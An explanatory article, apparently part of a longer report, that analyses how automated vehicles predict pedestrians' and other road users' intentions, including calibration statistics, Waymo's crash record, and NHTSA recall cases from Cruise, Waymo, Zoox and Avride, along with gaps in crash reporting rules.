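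When crossings are rare, predictions near zero have to be sorted into narrow groups. Ten equal groups would put almost everyone at a kerb in the lowest one, from 0 to 10%. If 2% of people step out and the model gives everyone a 0.2% chance, the prediction is ten times too low, and a car that brakes at 2%, as in the earlier example, would brake for nobody. Yet the gap is only 1.8 percentage points, which looks excellent in a summary. Groups such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 0.5%, 0.5% to 2% and 2% to 10% would make the problem much easier to see.

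The check also requires many people. The last column gives the approximate range in which the number of crossings would fall 95% of the time if the prediction were right.

| Predicted probability | People observed | Expected crossings | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 82 to 119 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 12 to 29 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 81 to 120 |

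A test on 1,000 people is too small to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. A large fleet can observe 100,000 people at kerbs, but the PIE dataset has only 1,842 pedestrians. Counting video frames instead of people doesn't help, because 30 frames of one woman at a kerb show nearly the same thing.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If 2% of people cross, a model that gives everyone a 2% chance of crossing is perfectly calibrated but can't identify who will cross. A model can also be calibrated overall but badly wrong for one group. Say 1,000 people each get a 10% prediction and 100 of them cross. The total is right, but if 63 out of 900 adults and 37 out of 100 children crossed, the model underestimates how likely children are to cross.

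The car's reaction makes its predictions harder to check, because slowing for a pedestrian makes her more likely to cross. Engineers can have the model record a separate probability of her crossing for each action the car might take, then score only the probability for the action it took against what she did.

### What the driverless record shows

Waymo's safety data page has the most detailed published figures from driverless service, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in 93 over the same distance, which makes its rate 93% lower. If the estimate of 93 crashes is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 84% to 97%.

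The estimate of 93 comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human count to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires and counts any alleged injury, regardless of fault. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number would be about 63, and Waymo's count of 7 would still be 89% lower.

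In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the written accounts of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Only one involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so the study alone can't establish that Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians. IIHS is independent of Waymo, although Teoh and Kidd have written guidance with Waymo researchers on such comparisons.

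The two studies imply different rates for human drivers, about 0.34 pedestrian crashes per million miles in Waymo's study and 0.08 in the one by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes and the extra weight on busy districts probably explain much of the gap. At the lower rate, about a quarter of Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 7, which is 69% fewer, though the comparison is rough because the cities and years differ.

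Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object that comparing sensor-laden new cars with an average fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study that Waymo cites and helped produce partly addresses this objection. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. But Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive, so it is hard to apply the UN standard of a competent human driver to Waymo's crash statistics.

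Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the record comes from limited areas with mild weather. IIHS president David Harkey similarly described the cars as safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

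Changes in reporting rules can also affect crash trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six this year. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for the crashes companies must report, which probably explains part of that fall.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than the average driver does. They are much weaker evidence that the cars infer intentions well, since a car that constantly monitors its surroundings and brakes quickly could have a low injury rate even if its forecasts were mediocre.

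### Cars struck from behind

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) gives a better idea of what happens in individual crashes. It reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos, reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light
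- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after it stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger
- 1 when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles

The six yielding crashes are the most relevant to prediction. The Waymo had to stop if a pedestrian was crossing, but if she was only waiting for a bus, the stop was needless and contributed to a serious crash. The review doesn't separate these cases, and it relies on Waymo's own accounts.

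Yielding may have contributed to another crash, in Palo Alto in December 2025. A Waymo turning right stopped inside a crosswalk for an approaching cyclist. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the side of the car and went to hospital with minor injuries. Understanding AI suggests that the cyclist might have missed the car if it had kept moving.

Waymo's smallest improvement over human drivers is in front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 instead of the expected 169 (48% fewer). Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven ones, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Cautious stopping has therefore not made rear-end crashes more common than for human drivers, but it may be one reason Waymo has reduced them less than other kinds.

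The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge. An SUV driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Police data also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same exclusion applies to both sides of the comparison, but it omits some of the harm a car can cause by stopping in the wrong place.

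### How many miles without a death

Injuries are common enough to compare, but pedestrian deaths are much rarer. If human drivers kill pedestrians at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance that they would drive *N* miles without a death is e^(−rN). To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is lower, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so N ≈ 3 / r

Drivers killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024. That is about 2.2 deaths per billion miles, based on Waymo's figure of 3.2 trillion miles for national driving in 2022. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 1.35 billion miles without a pedestrian death, five times Waymo's total.

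The rate on city streets is probably higher, which would reduce the number of miles needed. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes of all kinds over 222 billion miles in the areas where Waymo operated. They don't give the share that killed pedestrians, so the table uses both 18% (the pedestrian share of road deaths nationally) and one third.

| Human rate used | Pedestrian deaths per billion miles | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
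|---|---|---|---|
| National | 2.2 | 1.35 billion | 2.1 billion |
| City streets, 18% of fatal crashes | 4.0 | 750 million | 1.2 billion |
| City streets, one third of fatal crashes | 7.4 | 410 million | 650 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles fall short in every row, and the company doesn't publish a comparison for deaths alone because it has too few miles. The last column matters because of a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that a Waymo was one of the vehicles involved, though apparently not at fault. The human figures include drivers who were not at fault, so a fair count would probably have to include this crash.

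Even a much safer car could fail the test through bad luck. If its true fatality rate were half that of human drivers, it would have a 22% chance of completing the required miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%.

Waymo also combines miles from all its software versions, because separating them by version would make each comparison less certain. A new predictor starts with no miles, and a developer that updates it every few months would replace each version long before it had enough miles for a useful estimate of its death rate.

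## Finding prediction faults in vehicles on the road

With too few miles for useful statistics on a new version of the software, engineers learn about its faults mostly from single crashes and near misses, so they need a way to work out which part of the system failed. Five questions, in the order in which the software does its work, cover most cases:

- Did the system detect the road user?
- Did it classify them correctly?
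- Did it keep track of them?
- Did it assign them the right goal?
- Did the car leave enough room in case the prediction was wrong?

Recent US recalls have involved several kinds of fault. In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because the software might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). In another Zoox recall, the causes of 62 needless lane crossings included a classification fault in which the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). A third Zoox recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), concerned tracking. An e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it, and the robotaxi then began to move, though it didn't touch the rider. In Waymo's flooding recall, the fault was in the car's response. The car detected possibly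 impassable water on a 40-mph road but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Several answers can be "no" in the same crash, as in Tempe. To find out which faults mattered, an engineer can correct one at a time and rerun the crash in simulation. If the car stops when the software is given the right label, the classifier was a cause. If the planner is given a perfect forecast and the car still hits someone, the planner left too little room. The result is less certain when the other person would have reacted to the car's changed behavior.

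### Four mispredicted vehicles

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update that the company has already installed by the time it files. The table covers four crashes in which software mispredicted another vehicle's movement.

| Crash | What the software predicted | What happened | Vehicles recalled | Software fix |
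|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | An oncoming car in a right-turn lane would turn right | It went straight on and hit the Cruise car | 80 | 6 July 2022 |
| Cruise, 23 March 2023 | An articulated bus would keep moving forward | The bus slowed and the Cruise car ran into it | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo, 11 December 2023 | Not published | Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
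| Zoox, 8 April 2025 | A car edging out of a driveway would enter the lane | It stopped, and the two vehicles collided | 270 | 16 to 17 April 2025 |

In the first crash, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the other car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25-mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard in the junction to avoid a head-on collision. The other car instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

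The car's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, but its speed made a turn less likely. If the turn had a radius of 10 metres and the tyres could provide 9 m/s² of sideways grip, the car's maximum speed through it was √(9 × 10) ≈ 9.5 m/s, or 21 mph. Slowing to that from 40 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 16 metres, so a car still travelling at 40 mph any closer to the turn could not have made it. The filing doesn't give the distance at which the software made its prediction, so this calculation can't establish that the prediction was unreasonable at the time. As a car approaches a turn, a goal-inference system should check whether the car can still slow down enough to make it.

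Cruise argued that its software had to choose between two risks and picked the less serious one. The police considered the other driver most at fault. But Cruise reported that the updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Until it installed the update, the company stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove.

According to the filing, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. One event in that many turns is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 5 million. The recalled version was only three weeks old at the time of the crash, and Cruise didn't say how many of those turns were made with it.

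The articulated bus crash is stranger because the software had classified the bus correctly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the bus pulled out of a stop in front of the Cruise car, which detected both sections of the bus. The rear section then hid the front one. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, even as the bus slowed. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reports moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

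The fault therefore lay between tracking and prediction. Because the two sections were joined, the slowing rear was direct evidence that the front had slowed too, but the software gave more weight to the front section, which it could no longer detect. A forecast based only on the visible rear would probably have been better. Cruise had introduced the faulty code ten weeks earlier and replaced it two days after the crash. Cruise doesn't explain whether it changed how the software treats hidden sections in general or added a special case for articulated vehicles. If it added a special case, the same mistake could recur with other joined vehicles, such as a car towing a caravan.

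NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) provides less information. It describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in a shared center turn lane while the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

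Waymo reports that its software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but doesn't say what the software predicted. It might have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the truck towing it, or that it would drive off in the direction it was facing. These mistakes would need different fixes, because the first is an error about how towed vehicles follow the vehicle towing them, while the second is a failure to recognise that the pickup was being towed, which would be a classification fault.

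The second collision suggests a shared software fault rather than two separate errors, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare". Oddly towed vehicles may be rare, but that doesn't make a crash unlikely once a fleet meets one. A company can reduce the risk of repeat collisions by warning its other cars about a hazard as soon as one of them has hit it.

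The prediction in the Las Vegas crash was wrong and too confident. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the fault arose when a Zoox vehicle was travelling at over 40 mph and a car crept towards its lane from a driveway, then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out, and plan accordingly. In 2016, Google's software made the opposite mistake when it predicted that a bus would give way.

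The confidence of a forecast affects which plan looks best. Suppose the car can either swerve, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points if the other driver stops and none if they pull out, or brake hard, which carries a penalty of 20 points in both cases. Swerving has the lower average penalty only if the chance that the driver stops is below 2%. If drivers who creep forward stop 30% of the time but the car forecasts 1%, the planner will choose to swerve, even though the true average penalty is 300 points.

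According to Zoox's public account, as reported in heise online's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox recalls autonomous cabs after accident*, its vehicle slowed and swerved right while the other driver also braked and swerved. In that account the other car approached quickly, whereas the filing describes a vehicle that approached "incrementally". The difference affects the diagnosis because a fast approach, unlike a hesitant one, is a fairly good reason to expect a driver to pull out.

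### Recalls in 2026

The 2026 recall closest to these cases came from Avride, which was testing 223 vehicles with an operator on board. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), its cars could move into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle already there, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to intervene. Avride gave the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That could mean the software missed the other vehicle, predicted that it would make room, or accepted too small a gap. The fix prevents lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict, which suggests it could already identify at least some conflicts but changed lanes anyway. If so, the main problem was that it left too little room.

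Avride had installed the main fix on every car by 27 April. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May, citing 21 incidents that Avride had reported, and the company filed the recall on 19 August. Anyone following only recalls would have learned of the fault almost four months after the main fix was in place.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in July because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise a zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding other hazards. On one day in May, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. The report doesn't list mispredicting road users among the causes, although the consequences could easily have been worse than in the four crashes above.

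### Misreading a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and moved to the right but also hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise recalled 950 of its automated driving systems.

The five questions have to be asked twice here, once about the moments before the impact and once about those after it. Before the impact, there was no goal to infer, because the pedestrian wasn't choosing where to go. The car detected something and responded, but had very little time. After the impact, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side. It normally responded to many collisions by leaving the traffic lane, which is sensible if another car has scraped the door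 but dangerous if a person is on the ground in front of the car.

The worse fault was therefore that the software wrongly inferred what had just happened. It should have kept the car still until it could rule out that someone was under or in front of it. Cruise changed its collision-detection software so that the car would have remained stationary in this situation. A better pedestrian forecast would not have fixed this fault, but if it had predicted the other collision, it might have helped the car brake before the first impact.

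### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past. In December, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles and reported that no collisions had occurred (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

The clearest published case of a wrongly inferred objective involves Waymo cars and school buses. Waymo had designed its cars to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus could infer that it was blocking the bus and drive on to let it through. The car had detected the bus and was already yielding, but it misjudged what the bus driver wanted, which was for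 everyone to stay put until the children were clear.

The new software relies less on that inference and gives staying stopped for an active school bus priority over getting out of a vehicle's way. Where the law is clear, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate of what another driver wants, though the car still has to recognise when the rule applies.

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. Its chief safety officer claimed in December that this had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). There were already reasons to doubt that one fault explained everything:

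- Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 by 1 December, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports. If that count is right, at least eight had another cause or no explanation.
- Atlanta's schools reported six passings since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't explain any that took place before it.

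Austin's district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. The company refused, according to the district.

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were a low standard for comparison there.

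The first publicly identifiable error was a person's classification of the bus, although from outside the incident looks like the autumn fault. The fix to the priority rule could not have helped, because the rule depends on recognising that the signals are active. The software could have treated the person's answer as one piece of evidence and checked it against its own view of the flashing lights. It would be reasonable to require a second confirmation before the car moves, because a wrong "no" sends it past children, which is worse than the passenger delay caused by a wrong "yes".

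NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it had opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a passing leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it. NHTSA will have to establish whether the old fault survived or the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote workers.

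### The death on Interstate 80

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 on foot in Vallejo, California. He died at the scene. The driver told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise, so it isn't an ADS as defined here. NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man On California* notes that under California law, the driver remains responsible for operating the car safely.

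The Los Angeles Times article *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* gives the California Highway Patrol's account of the dashcam video. The man walked from the right shoulder into the path of the Tesla, which was travelling at about 70 mph. The car braked and steered left, but its right front hit him. Police have not announced whether the driver or the software braked and steered. At least one other vehicle apparently hit him as he lay in the road.

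These facts don't establish a prediction fault. At 70 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 2.2 seconds before it would otherwise hit someone. CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* puts the Tesla in the second lane from the left. At 1.5 metres per second, the man would have needed about 2.5 seconds to cross one 3.7-metre lane before reaching the car's lane, or about five seconds to cross two. The reports don't give the number of lanes.

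Even five seconds would not show whether the prediction was wrong, because the cameras may not have picked him up in the dark. If the system first detected him 50 metres ahead and braked at once, the car would still have hit him at about 37 mph, even with no error in its forecast. The system may equally have detected him earlier and predicted that he would stay on the shoulder. Or it may never have responded, and the driver braked late. The video can help establish when he became visible, but only the car's data could show what the software predicted.

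### What the reporting rules leave out

NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021, and *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to automated driving system (ADS) crashes that require a tow. Less serious ADS crashes go into monthly reports, generally if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the automated vehicle struck something. The order covers driver-assistance systems only in the more serious crashes, and only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash.

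The definition of a crash is broad enough to include cases in which an automated car's braking or steering contributed to a collision between others, but it requires an impact. None of the passings described in the school-bus recall would have had to be reported. NHTSA opened its investigation of them after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency reasoned from Waymo's two million miles a week that earlier incidents were highly likely (*PE25013 Open Resume*, 2025), but a crash database could not be used to find them.

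NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the added work for companies. That is a reasonable objection to reporting every hard stop. A rule covering only illegal passings of school buses and cases in which a pedestrian had to jump clear would create much less work and reveal faults before they injured anyone.

The agency also declined to add independent verification, partly because it would delay reports that are most useful while the evidence is fresh. It can investigate further when it suspects a defect, but until it does, the public mostly has the company's own description. Before publishing the reports, NHTSA removes personal details and information that companies claim as confidential, though it limits what they can claim. A company can mention a wrong prediction in the free-text narrative, but if the narrative is redacted, outsiders lose the part of the report most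 likely to identify the cause.

Recall filings provide more detail, but companies write those too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a longer version of the left-turn filing, calls the crash a "singular, exceptional event" and says the company filed because NHTSA suggested it. The form lists a communications manager as Cruise's representative. The description of the defect starts with the hard braking and mentions the mistaken prediction only several sentences later, so a quick reader could easily classify the crash as a braking fault.

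The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise and Waymo left it empty or marked it "not reported" in all of their filings described here, including the school-bus recall. Some causes appear elsewhere in the filings, but nobody can reliably count prediction faults from forms completed this way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers Cruise's last large recall, of 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up close behind. It lists three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the path of the road user behind, poorer sensor readings at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) adds that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. The agency had data on 7,632 hard-braking events, including justified stops. Neither document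 breaks the crashes down by cause, so wrong predictions could account for anywhere from none to all ten.

### What an investigator needs recorded

None of these recall forms contains what the NTSB published about Tempe, a moment-by-moment log of the software's labels and predictions. To answer the five questions, an investigator needs records from at least 30 seconds before the event until the car is safely stationary:

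- the raw sensor data, to establish when a road user was detectable
- every label and tracked position, including changes of label and lost or merged tracks
- every predicted goal or path, with its probability and the time of the prediction
- the plans the car considered, why it rejected the others, and any limit that delayed or weakened its braking
- the commands to the brakes and steering, the car's actual response, and any input from a driver
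- each question to a remote worker, the images the worker had, the answer and the delay
- the exact versions of the software and map

Predictions take up too little storage to justify leaving them out of the record. Suppose a car predicts 12 paths for each of 50 road users, with a position every half-second for 11 seconds, and updates them ten times a second. At four bytes per coordinate, it produces 50 × 12 × 22 × 2 × 4 × 10 ≈ 1.1 million bytes per second. Thirty seconds of predictions take up about 32 megabytes, less than many short phone videos. The raw sensor data is far larger, but the car only has to keep it after a trigger such as an impact, a hard stop or passing a school bus.

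Federal rules are a long way from this, even for driver-assistance systems. In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new cars with such systems to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. The new recommendations replaced two older ones on data recording and reporting, which the board closed as "Unacceptable Action". The requested records would help settle who was controlling the Tesla on Interstate 80, but they would not include what its software predicted about the man.

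An end-to-end network may have no list of goals or paths to log. The company should then save the exact network along with the sensor data, so that investigators can rerun the crash. They can move or remove the pedestrian in the rerun and measure how the car's plan changes. They can also use these reruns to test any written explanation the network produced.
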